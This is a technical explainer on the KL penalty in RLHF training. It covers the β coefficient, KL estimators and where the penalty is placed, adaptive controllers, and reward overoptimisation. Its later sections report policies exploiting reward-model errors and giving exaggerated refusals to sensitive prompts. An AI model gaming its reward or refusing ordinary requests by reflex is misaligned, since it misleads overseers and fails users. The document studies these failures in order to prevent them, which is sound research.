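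Ouyang and colleagues found that people rated the InstructGPT policy best at a β of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poorly at 0 and at 2. If one response scores a point higher than another, the optimal policy at a β of 0.02 multiplies the reference policy's odds of producing it over the other by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. At a β of 2, it multiplies those odds by only 1.65. If the reward model's scores were spread ten times as widely, the same two optimal policies would require β values of 0.2 and 20.

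The KL penalty also depends on response length. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm, and therefore the KL penalty, is a sum over tokens. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that this sum grows at least in proportion to length when the policy differs systematically from the reference at a constant fraction of positions. The reward for a finished response usually does not grow with length.

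The optimal policy must score at least as well as the reference model on reward minus the KL penalty, so its penalty cannot exceed the reward it gains over the reference. With a verifiable reward, that gain is at most 1, so at β = 0.01 the policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 100 nats. This allows an average of 1 nat per token over a 100-token answer but only 0.01 over a 10,000-token solution. A β that barely constrains short answers can therefore keep long ones fairly close to the reference.

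Software also differs in whether it sums the penalty over tokens, as the example code in Lambert's lecture does, or averages it. For responses of 500 tokens, an averaged penalty with β = 0.05 equals a summed penalty with β = 0.0001. When lengths vary, averaging also changes the form of the optimum, because it penalizes a nat of drift less in a long response than in a short one. Comparing β values from two papers therefore requires knowing the reward's scale, the typical response length, and whether the penalty is summed or averaged in each.

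Even these are not enough to transfer a good β from one run to another. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) varied β with two reward models. With the 13-billion-parameter model, overall performance fell sharply as β shrank, while with the 70-billion-parameter model it held up at low values and was better at a smaller β. In practice, the best β also depends on how far the reward model can be trusted, which the formula leaves out because it takes the reward as given. The best β depends on the test too. Scores on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges the responses, were highest at the lowest β tried, probably because the reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* took a more practical approach, choosing β ad hoc, mostly 0.02, to keep the KL divergence in a range the team considered reasonable.

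### The penalty as part of the target

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility accounts for new evidence, then rescales the results to get a posterior distribution. Here the reference model is the prior, e^(r/β) represents the evidence, and π* is the posterior.

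In the three-response example, subtracting 2 from every score gives −2, −1 and 0 and leaves the optimum unchanged. At β = 1 the exponentials of these scores are 0.14, 0.37 and 1, which can serve as the probabilities of accepting each response. If we sample many responses from the reference model and accept them with these probabilities, about 27% survive. The survivors are A, B and C in proportions of 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37, exactly the optimum at β = 1. So π* is the reference model conditioned on acceptance, and β sets how strict the acceptance test is. At β = 10 the acceptance probabilities are 0.82, 0.90 and 1, so most responses pass. At β = 0.5 they are the squares of those at β = 1, as if every response had to pass the β = 1 test twice.

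The KL coefficient β changes which policy is optimal, rather than only slowing the policy's progress towards the highest reward. With no KL penalty, the optimal policy produces only the top-scoring response, or several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues stress that neither better exploration nor a perfect reward model would prevent this, because plain reward maximisation always penalises probability on anything but the best response. They acknowledge that a single best output may be all anyone wants for translation or summarisation, but reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

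This reading also separates two ways a run can fail. The target policy may be bad, because the reward model is wrong or β is badly chosen, in which case a better optimiser will only reach a bad policy more reliably. Or the target may be good, but training may fail to approximate it.

Korbak and colleagues go further and question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that language models degenerate when trained to maximise reward without a KL term, while methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well, so the divergence must explain the success. Many runs with verifiable rewards now succeed at β = 0, which weakens the first claim. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning is equivalent to minimising KL to π* only when the penalty is present, so the Bayesian interpretation does not apply to those runs.

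Korbak and colleagues also admit that their account gives little guidance on choosing β and does not explain a regularity that Bai and colleagues reported in 2022: during RLHF training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The formula does produce this pattern for small changes. When β is large, the gain in mean reward is about V/β and the KL divergence is about V/(2β²), where V is the variance of the scores under the reference model. The gain is then proportional to the square root of the divergence:

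$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] \;\approx\; \sqrt{2V\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

This only partly answers the question, because it compares the optimal policies at different values of β, while Bai and colleagues followed policies through training.

### Whether training reaches the optimum

The derivation allows π to be any probability distribution, but a language model has a finite set of weights and may not be able to represent π*. The search is also harder, because the objective has a single peak over probability distributions but is not guaranteed to have one over a network's weights. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) notes, for a training game between two models, that proving a solution exists among policies does not show that any one set of weights achieves it, or that gradient-based training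 will find it.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that following the exact gradient of the penalised objective reduces the KL divergence to π*. PPO approximates this gradient using a batch of samples, a critic's predictions and the clip. The samples matter most when good responses are rare. If the reference model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 solves it 69% of the time. But a run that samples eight answers per prompt will at first produce a correct answer in fewer than one in 1,000 groups of eight.

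Researchers disagree about how much of π* a trained policy will cover. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that minimising KL(π‖π*) leads a model to concentrate on some high-probability regions of the target and neglect others. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this common view holds only for restricted distributions, such as a single bell curve, and that a flexible enough model can match the whole target. However, their argument assumes that training reaches the optimum, and a real run may stop well before that.

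Early experiments suggest that some PPO runs stopped short of the optimal policy. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the reference. The optimal policy for a given reward model and β has a single KL divergence from the reference, so these runs cannot all have reached it.

Rafailov and colleagues compared PPO with DPO by training GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with 22 runs across all methods. At the same KL divergence, PPO earned less reward than DPO, even when PPO was given the true reward. Since no policy can earn more than π* at the same divergence, the PPO policies must have been below the optimum. The task was small and the result may depend on their PPO implementation, but PPO had the same objective as DPO and a better source of reward. Other runs collapse before getting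 close to π*.

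## Estimating the KL penalty and adjusting its coefficient

The formula for the optimal policy assumes that training applies the KL penalty exactly, but training software estimates the penalty from the responses in each batch. Some common estimation methods weaken the penalty, change the policy it favours, or make the run collapse. The same β can therefore have quite different effects in two programs.

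### Three estimators

Like Z in the formula for the optimal policy, the exact KL divergence for a prompt is a sum over far too many responses to enumerate. But it is also an average over the policy's own responses, so a sample of those responses gives an estimate. Since the divergence adds up over tokens, the software can score each token separately and sum the results. For each sampled token it needs only the ratio of two probabilities:

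$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{token})}{\pi(\text{token})}$$

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators built from this ratio:

$$k_1 = -\log\rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log\rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \log\rho$$

Suppose the policy gives a sampled token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25. Then ρ is 0.5, k1 is 0.693, k2 is 0.240 and k3 is 0.193. If the two probabilities are reversed, ρ is 2 and k1 becomes −0.693, while k2 stays at 0.240 and k3 rises to 0.307. The KL divergence is never negative, but k1 is negative for any token that has a higher probability under the reference model than under the policy.

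The table shows both cases at one position in a response, where only three tokens are possible. The exact KL divergence there is 0.173 nats.

| Token | Policy | Reference model | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.240 | 0.193 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the policy's samples | | | 0.173 | 0.180 | 0.173 |

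On average k1 and k3 give the exact divergence, so they are unbiased. k2 is about 4% too high here.

k3 is k1 plus ρ − 1. The added term averages 0 over the policy's samples, because multiplying ρ by the policy's probability gives the reference probability, and the reference probabilities add up to 1. It therefore leaves the average of k1 unchanged while cancelling much of its variation. And since log ρ is never larger than ρ − 1, k3 is never negative.

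Schulman compared the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. With a true divergence of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value would therefore take about 40,000 independent samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. With a true divergence of 0.5, the standard deviations of k1 and k3 were much closer, at 2 and 1.7 times the true value, while k2 overestimated the divergence by 25% on average.

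k3 can also be very large for individual tokens. If the policy samples a token to which it gives a probability of 0.001 and the reference model gives 0.5, k1 is −6.2 but k3 is 493.

Using the whole next-token distribution also reduces the noise. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) develops an estimator that calculates the exact divergence at each position in a sampled response. In the table, it would give 0.173 whichever token the policy sampled. Some noise remains because the responses are still a sample, but the estimate is unbiased and varies less than k1. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) describes the extra computation as negligible, since the policy produces the full distribution during training anyway. However, the software has to compare tens of thousands of probabilities per position instead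 of one, and Schulman gives memory and simpler code as reasons for storing only the sampled token's probability.

### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

Classic PPO subtracts β times the KL estimate from each token's reward. The penalty then affects the policy through the advantages, just as the reward model's score does. Software treats the penalty as a constant when computing gradients.

GRPO adds β times k3 to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, rather than changing the reward. Automatic differentiation then computes how changing the network's weights would change k3 for the sampled tokens, and the update moves the weights to reduce k3.

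Both placements appear to penalise the same divergence, but each uses only part of its gradient. For any estimator k, the gradient of its average over the policy's samples has two parts:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k\, \nabla \log \pi]$$

Changing the weights changes both the estimate k for each token and how often the policy samples that token. Putting k in the loss captures only the first effect, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed, while putting it in the reward captures only the second. An estimator can therefore have the right average value and still push the policy in the wrong direction.

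For k1, the first part averages 0 because the policy's probabilities always add up to 1. Putting k1 in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, while putting it in the loss adds noise but no penalty, whatever β is.

The three-token example shows how the other combinations behave. A network gives each token a raw score, or logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The next table shows the average push that each version of the penalty gives each logit at β = 1.

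| Estimator and placement | Token A (policy 0.50, reference 0.25) | Token B (policy 0.25, reference 0.50) | Token C (both 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | −0.26 | +0.22 | +0.04 |
| k1 in the reward | −0.26 | +0.22 | +0.04 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | −0.26 | +0.22 | +0.04 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.01 | −0.03 | +0.04 |
| k3 in the loss | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |

k3 in the reward does the most harm. The policy already gives token B half the probability that the reference model does, and this penalty lowers it further. The reason is that k3 is positive whether a token has become too common or too rare, and a penalty in the reward always discourages the token that receives it. With k1, a token that has become too rare gets a negative penalty, in effect a bonus, which helps to restore it.

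k2 has the opposite combination of properties to k3: its average is biased, but its gradient in the loss is correct for a single token. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derive this result along with the errors in the other loss terms. They found loss terms of the faulty kind in open-source projects such as TRL and Open Instruct, and in the published pseudocode for GRPO. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, make a related criticism, that implementations such as GRPO's may follow principles for estimating a number when the term's job is to serve as a loss.

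### A different divergence and a different optimum

Putting k3 in the loss does keep the policy near the reference model, but the penalty differs from the intended one. Its gradient is that of the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), which swaps the two models. Tang and Munos call this effect incidental. They point out that k1 + λ(ρ − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the intended divergence for any λ, so λ should affect only the noise. In the loss, however, λ sets the strength of the penalty, so k3 (λ = 1) applies one and k1 (λ = 0) does not.

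The forward divergence leads to a different optimal policy. For a choice among complete responses, it is

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{c - r(y)}$$

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take again the prompt with three responses, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the reward model gives scores of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the intended penalty leads to probabilities of 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37, while the forward version leads to 0.32, 0.17 and 0.51. At β = 0.1 the intended penalty leaves about 0.01% of the probability on the two lower-scoring responses, and the forward version leaves about 5.5%. A β tuned for one placement therefore may not suit the other.

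In a response of many tokens, an early token affects which later positions the policy reaches, and the policy may differ greatly from the reference model at some of them. A penalty in the reward can account for this effect, because a token's advantage includes the penalties that come after it. A loss term applied token by token omits the effect, even when the gradient at each position is correct. Tang and Munos note that k3 in such a loss does not correspond exactly to any divergence between complete responses, because it uses the forward divergence at each position but samples the positions from the policy.

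These errors had little effect in their experiments when the policy stayed close to the reference model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient gave similar rewards at the same KL divergence. Putting k1 in the loss gave the highest KL divergence for a given reward, as expected, because that penalty has no effect.

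The difference was much larger when the two models started far apart. Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence alone. With k3 in the loss, the divergence barely changed. The correct token-level gradient lowered it, and a gradient that included the effect on later tokens lowered it faster. Training with a reward falls between these two experiments, and is closer to this one when a run is long or β is small.

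### Training results for four configurations

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both placements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with a verifiable reward and β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. For each prompt, the policy generated five responses of up to 1,024 tokens. They used RLOO instead of PPO, so errors in a critic could not affect the comparison. In these runs, all samples came from the current policy.

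| Configuration | Gradient of the intended KL penalty | Training result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Unbiased | Stable, with the best test scores |
| k1 in the loss | Biased; averages 0 | Unstable at some values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Biased; follows the forward divergence | Stable, but with lower test scores |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was more stable, and at β = 0.05 it performed much as it did without a penalty. Since the penalty's gradient averages 0, Shah and colleagues suggest that its noise caused the instability. A larger β amplifies this noise without adding any pull towards the reference model. If a run with this penalty drifts, raising β to restrain it may therefore destabilise it further.

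Of the two stable configurations, k1 in the reward produced better models than k3 in the loss in tests by Shah and colleagues. The tests used two sets of mathematics problems and college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training task. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average gain was 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on the science questions. For Llama, it was 15.94% on mathematics and 3.65% on science. These are relative improvements, so a rise from 50% to 53% correct counts as 6%.

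Another experiment supports the gradient explanation. Using the same estimator in both the reward and the loss restores the missing part of the gradient. k3 caused collapse when it was in the reward alone, but with k3 in both places, Qwen trained stably over 150 steps at β = 0.1. This version also outperformed the one with k3 in the loss alone and had the best scores on the science questions.

The performance gap between the two stable configurations is harder to interpret. Shah and colleagues compared them at equal values of β, but the same β restrains the policy by different amounts in each. Both did better with a smaller β, so the configuration with the weaker effective penalty would have had an advantage. They measured entropy and the forward divergence during training and found that neither directly explained the gap. Comparing the configurations at equal drift from the reference model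 would help explain it.

The tests also give little support for using any KL penalty when the reward is verifiable and the samples are fresh. In an additional experiment on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 performed best with no KL penalty. The two unstable configurations again tended to reduce performance.

### Samples from an older policy

All the gradient results above assume that the current policy generated the samples, which is only partly true in most runs. PPO and GRPO often make several updates on one batch, and after the first update the policy no longer matches the one that generated the samples. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a function that calculates k3, the average k3 value then still measures how much the two models differ but no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction.

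The usual correction multiplies each token's estimate by an importance weight, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. If the probability has risen from 0.4 to 0.5, the weight is 1.25, because the current policy would sample the token 1.25 times as often. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, found that GRPO applies this kind of weight to the reward part of its objective but not to the KL term.

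Restoring the weight also corrects the gradient at each token. Because the weight contains the policy's current probability, differentiating the product of weight and estimate produces both parts of the gradient:

$$\nabla(w\,k_3) = w\,\nabla k_3 + w\,k_3\,\nabla\log\pi$$

This holds even on the first update, when every weight is 1. But the software must differentiate the weight as well as the estimate. If it treats the weight as a fixed number, the second part will be missing. The correction still ignores how a token affects later positions. Including that effect requires a weight for the whole response, which is a product of many ratios and becomes very noisy for long responses.

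Zhang and colleagues built a family of training methods around correctly weighted penalties and tested them on Qwen3-4B. After 400 steps, a version with the usual direction of KL reached 50.7% accuracy on the 2025 AIME competition, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem, compared with 33.5% for GRPO and 44.7% for DAPO, a modified form of GRPO. These gains can't be attributed to the weighting alone, because the new methods also changed the clipping, measured drift from a reference model that they updated during training, and used DAPO's techniques for selecting prompts.

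Shah and colleagues tested training on older samples by letting one process generate responses while another trained the policy, a common way to save time in large runs. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on a number puzzle called Countdown, with a β of 0.005 and asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, where a higher level allows the samples to be more updates out of date. Training was unstable without a KL penalty, and also with k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward. It was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, although neither has an exactly correct gradient when the samples are old. A similar run with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH gave the same pattern. A penalty that had lowered performance with fresh samples therefore helped to stabilise these runs.

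### The adaptive controller

Even with a correct gradient, a fixed β does not fix how far the policy moves. To make runs with different random seeds comparable, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target KL divergence and adjusted β throughout training to reach it. Lambert gives the rule as

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

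where KL_t is the divergence measured on the current batch. If it is above the target, β rises and pulls the policy back. If it is below, β falls and lets the policy move further.

Suppose the target is 10 nats and the measured divergence is 15. The relative error is 0.5, which the rule clips to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the divergence stays at 15, β takes about 35 updates to double. Without the clip, it would rise by 5% per update and double in about 14. The clip slows the controller but limits the change in β from any one noisy measurement to 2%.

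The controller adapts β to the scale of the reward. If every score doubles, it will move β towards twice its old value, whereas a fixed β would need retuning. β can change greatly over a whole run, since 500 increases of 2% multiply it by about 20,000.

But it is too slow to stop a sudden failure. If the policy breaks down over ten updates, β can rise by only 22% in that time. The delay can also cause overshooting. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so the divergence is 0 and β falls by 2% per update. If the policy takes 50 updates to come close to a target of 10 nats, β will have lost almost two thirds of its initial value by then. The policy is likely to pass the target with a weak penalty, and β would need about 51 updates at its maximum rate to return to its initial value. Starting with a β close to the final value doesn't avoid this, because β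 falls at first whatever its starting value.

Other parts of reinforcement learning have used similar controllers. The 2017 PPO paper included one that doubled or halved its coefficient when the divergence from the sampling policy was too far from a target. That reacts much faster but in coarse steps. Lambert also mentions later work on constrained reinforcement learning that used full PID controllers, which respond to the error's current size, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Responding to the rate of change can reduce overshooting, but it adds settings to tune and makes the controller more sensitive to noise.

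The target is also hard to choose, because neither the reward model nor the reference model indicates how many nats of drift are appropriate. A target chosen for short answers becomes much stricter per token if responses grow during training. The controller also lowers β when drift is below the target, so the target is not just an upper limit. If a policy has found good responses after 4 nats of drift and the target is 10, the controller will keep lowering β and encourage the policy to move further, even if the extra reward comes only from errors in the reward model. If good responses require 20 nats, the same target will keep the policy from reaching them.

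### The return to a fixed coefficient

Most current recipes use a small fixed β or no KL penalty at all. Lambert notes that TRL, a widely used training library, removed its adaptive controller when its developers rewrote the code, and that Open Instruct uses a fixed β of 0.05 in the loss. He doesn't explain why TRL made the change, but simplicity was probably a large part of the appeal. A controller replaces one setting with several, including the target, the gain of 0.1 and the clipping range. It also changes the optimal policy whenever it changes β, and a rise in reward may only mean that the penalty has fallen. The spread of verifiable rewards has weakened the case for controlling drift precisely.

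Some recipes now adjust the reference model instead of β. Zhang and colleagues replace the reference with the current policy at regular intervals, or when a running average of the KL divergence per token exceeds a target. When the divergence exceeds its target, Ziegler's controller instead strengthens the pull back towards the original model. A reset brings the measured divergence down to 0 and lets the policy continue from where it is, so the target limits how far the policy moves between resets but not over the whole run.

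*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives how resets relate to β. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, every round multiplies the policy's probabilities by a factor of e^(r/β). After k rounds, the policy is the optimal one for the original reference model at a coefficient of β/k, so five rounds at β = 0.5 lead to the same policy as one round at 0.1. In the paper's experiments, resets and a lower β produced equivalent reward-model scores, but resets achieved a significantly higher true reward. The formula for the optimum cannot explain this difference, so the path that training takes must have caused it. Two policies with the same reward-model score can differ in how much of that score comes from the reward model's errors.

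## A penalty that is too weak: reward overoptimisation and training collapse

When the KL coefficient β is too low, a run can end in reward overoptimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising as the policy gets worse, or in training collapse, where the score breaks down too. An overoptimised run has usually produced a better policy earlier, so its earlier checkpoints are worth testing. A collapsed run may have failed before its policy improved.

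### How the score and the quality come apart

In a small example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) sampled answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" from a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and kept the one that a small reward model scored highest. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement. The top answer out of ten was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the small model and 0.48 on the large one. The top answer out of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which scored 0.90 on the small model but −0.34 on the large one. Results from a single prompt are noisy, though. The top answer out of 30,000 was a description of a pothole, which scored well on both models.

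Reinforcement learning makes the same kind of selection in every batch, and each selection changes which responses the policy samples next. Random errors in the scores would make this wasteful but not harmful. Suppose a score s is the true quality q plus independent noise z, both normally distributed around 0. The expected quality of a response with score s is then

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

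If noise and quality vary equally, quality rises by half a point for each extra point of score, so it never falls as the score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute an actual fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better and give its highest scores to answers far longer than anyone wants.

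A weak KL penalty does little to stop the policy from moving toward responses that the reward model overrates. As these responses become more common, the policy's typical output looks less like the text the reward model was trained on. The scores therefore become less reliable, and a larger share of each further gain in score comes from the reward model's errors.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a way to detect overoptimisation without new human judgements. They split their comparisons into halves, trained a reward model on each, and optimised policies against one model while scoring them with the other. The two scores agreed early in training, but the second model's score later fell behind because the policies had been exploiting errors in the first model that the second did not share.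 They acknowledge that the method misses any errors the two models have in common.

Bai and colleagues also saw one policy overoptimise on some prompts and remain undertrained on others. Earlier in the project, many of their policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Scores on ordinary requests were still well within the range in the comparison data, but scores on prompts written to provoke harmful answers were at the top of it, where a reward model has few examples. A refusal is easy to learn and hard to improve on, so the policy had little left to gain on those prompts except by exploiting the reward model's errors. A higher β would have restrained both kinds of response, including the helpful ones that still needed to improve. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by training on a larger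 share of ordinary requests.

### Pattern collapse in dialogue

The "pattern collapse" that Zheng and colleagues saw in dialogue was a failure of this kind. They used a plain version of PPO, and both people and GPT-4 compared its responses with those of the supervised model. Responses became longer, perplexity fell and KL grew around the time the reward diverged from the judges' verdicts, but there was no warning sign in the training loss.

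On a fixed set of prompts, the distribution of reward scores kept its shape while training was stable and developed a long tail after the collapse. This fits a policy that has found patterns that score unusually high on some prompts. A plot of the average reward would show only a smooth rise. Zheng and colleagues argue that prompts differ in how much reward a good answer can receive, so the best policy should come before the tail appears.

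Some remedies only delayed the problem. Normalising the rewards and clipping them to within 0.3 of their mean kept a run steady for a time, but reward, KL and the other measures kept climbing in the same way. The researchers concluded that a longer run would also end in pattern collapse. Among the constraints on the policy itself, only a KL penalty or an explicit entropy bonus gave lasting stability, and runs with the entropy bonus failed when one threshold was changed by 10%.

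They then varied the weight of the KL penalty. The weaker the penalty, the higher the reward and the further the policy drifted from the supervised model, as the formula for the optimal policy predicts. This result does not show which weight gave the best responses, because a higher reward had already proved a poor guide to quality in these runs.

Training also fluctuated at the start with every penalty weight. The fluctuations went away only when Zheng and colleagues added a constraint based on importance sampling, which made the final policy worse. Early fluctuation is therefore not good evidence that β is too low.

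### The curve of true reward against drift

To measure how far a policy can drift before quality falls, Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They used these scores to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs. They then used PPO to train a policy against a small model, with β set to 0 in nearly all runs, and scored the results with the large model. This let them measure the true reward at every stage, which would be very expensive with human labellers.

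The true reward first rose and then fell, and a simple curve fitted it well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here R is the gain over the starting policy, and the constants a and b depend on the reward model. (The paper writes them as α and β, but this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) a sets the gain per unit of distance, and b sets how quickly that gain shrinks as the policy moves away. The curve cannot be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

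Setting the slope to 0 gives the peak:

$$a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{a/b-1}, \qquad R(d^*) = b\,d^*$$

With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 20 nats.

| KL from the reference model, in nats | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
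| 40 | 6.3 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.84 |

The curve is fairly flat around its peak. Any drift between 10 and 40 nats gives over 90% of the best possible gain, so a run with these constants would not need a very precise β. At 148 nats the policy is no better than when it started. For any a and b, the gain returns to zero at e times the peak's distance, or about 7.4 times its KL.

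In the unpenalised runs, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly linearly. A run that peaked after 1,000 steps would therefore lose its whole gain by about step 2,700.

The peak is very sensitive to the reward model. Lowering b from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41 and raises the best reward from 1.79 to 2.24. Gao and colleagues found that a hardly changed with the size of the reward model, while b fell smoothly as the model grew. With a larger reward model, the policy can therefore drift further before the reward peaks. Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started better, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

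These KL values do not apply to other optimisation methods. Picking the best of 60,000 responses corresponds to only about 10 nats, and PPO needed far more KL than such selection both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. The curve for picking the best response also has a different form, d(a − bd).

### What later work added to the curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) tested the curve on DPO-family methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true reward. The curve still fitted, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the results support a rise followed by a fall more strongly than they support the exact formula. Correcting the objective for response length did not prevent the fall and may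 have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data, beyond the fact that reward models with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model the true rewards of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the gain over the starting policy is at most

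$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because comparisons carry information only about the responses that appear in them. Once K exceeds it, further drift cannot add to the maximum gain, and the policy risks chasing errors instead.

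Extra data helps slowly because the second term grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With p = 1, that term is about 7 nats for 600 comparisons and 13 for 300,000, so five hundred times as much data raises the maximum gain by only about 37%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the best gain closely followed the square root of log M. Aouad and colleagues reweighted or selected responses that the starting policy had already produced, and did not train a policy by reinforcement learning. Their figures in nats are therefore not suitable targets for PPO, which needs more KL to reach the same gain.

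The source of the new comparisons also matters. If researchers stop a run, collect comparisons between the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model on them, its scores become valid again for the kind of responses the policy now produces. Gao and colleagues calculate that covering a distance d in k such rounds adds b·d·log k to the true reward. With the constants above, four rounds would raise the reward at 100 nats from 0.79 to 6.3. This is probably far too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

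An experiment by Bai and colleagues supports the direction of the effect, though not its size. They trained one policy with about 44,000 of their original comparisons and another with a mixture of the same size, two thirds of which came from improved policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

All these curves use a model in place of human judgement. They reflect the reward model's errors in predicting its labels but not the labellers' errors about what people want, so true quality may peak earlier than the curves show.

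### Runs that break down before the peak

A weak penalty can also make training collapse. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin, Lin and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, with PPO on the public comparisons from Bai and colleagues, and tuned the settings by grid search. For β between 0.05 and 0.3, a smaller β led to a higher final reward. Below 0.05, the policy collapsed before it reached the highest possible reward, and ended worse than the policy trained at 0.05. This pattern held across more than 20 independent runs.

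The collapsed policies suddenly refused to answer or stopped mid-sentence. Average response length and reward dropped. Reward overoptimisation and training collapse can both result from a weak penalty, but they look quite different in the training logs.

| | Pattern collapse (Zheng and colleagues) | Training collapse (Lin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Keeps rising, with a long tail of high scores | Drops suddenly |
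| Responses | Longer and more uniform | Shorter, with refusals and unfinished sentences |
| Loss | Training loss converges smoothly | Critic's loss rises sharply |

The result below 0.05 contradicts the idealised theory. In the formula for the optimal policy π*, the average reward can only rise as β falls:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(r) \;\ge\; 0$$

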